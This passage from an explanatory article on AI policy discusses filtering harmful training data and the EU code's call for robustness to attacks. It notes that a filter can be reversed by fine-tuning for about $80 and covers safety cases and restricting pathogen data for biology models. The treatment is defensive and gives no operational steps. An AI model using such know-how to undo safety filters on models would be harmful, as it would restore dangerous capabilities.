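Official guidance encourages filtering but leaves the details to developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys evidence and sets no requirements, discusses removing harmful training data as one of several technical safeguards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act, gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. Companies that sign it commit to measures that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release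 the model.

The code sets no minimum for the training steps or dollars needed to reverse a filter. A filter that costs $80 to reverse would hardly count as robust for an open-weight model if the missing data are public, but it might be adequate for a model on a company's own servers, where users can't retrain it.

Filtering may still help the developer of such a closed model make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer might argue, for example, that the model can't help with a weapon because it lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that resistance to many kinds of attack, including attacks on the weights that ordinary users could never carry out, would be strong evidence for this. A low exam score would be much weaker evidence. A regulator would need the attack results to check the argument, but developers rarely publish them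 for their filters.

Some researchers also want to restrict access to the data used to train biology models. In 2026, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much they could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities, and restricting access to the riskier levels. Maiwald and colleagues see some support for this in their results. Their models needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well, so restricting data on a few families could limit what a model learns about them with little effect on its other abilities.

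Such controls would also make filtering more durable, since an attacker would have to obtain the missing data before paying for computing. They would help most with measurements that laboratories haven't yet published. Most of the viral sequences in the protein experiment are already public, and people may have copied them.
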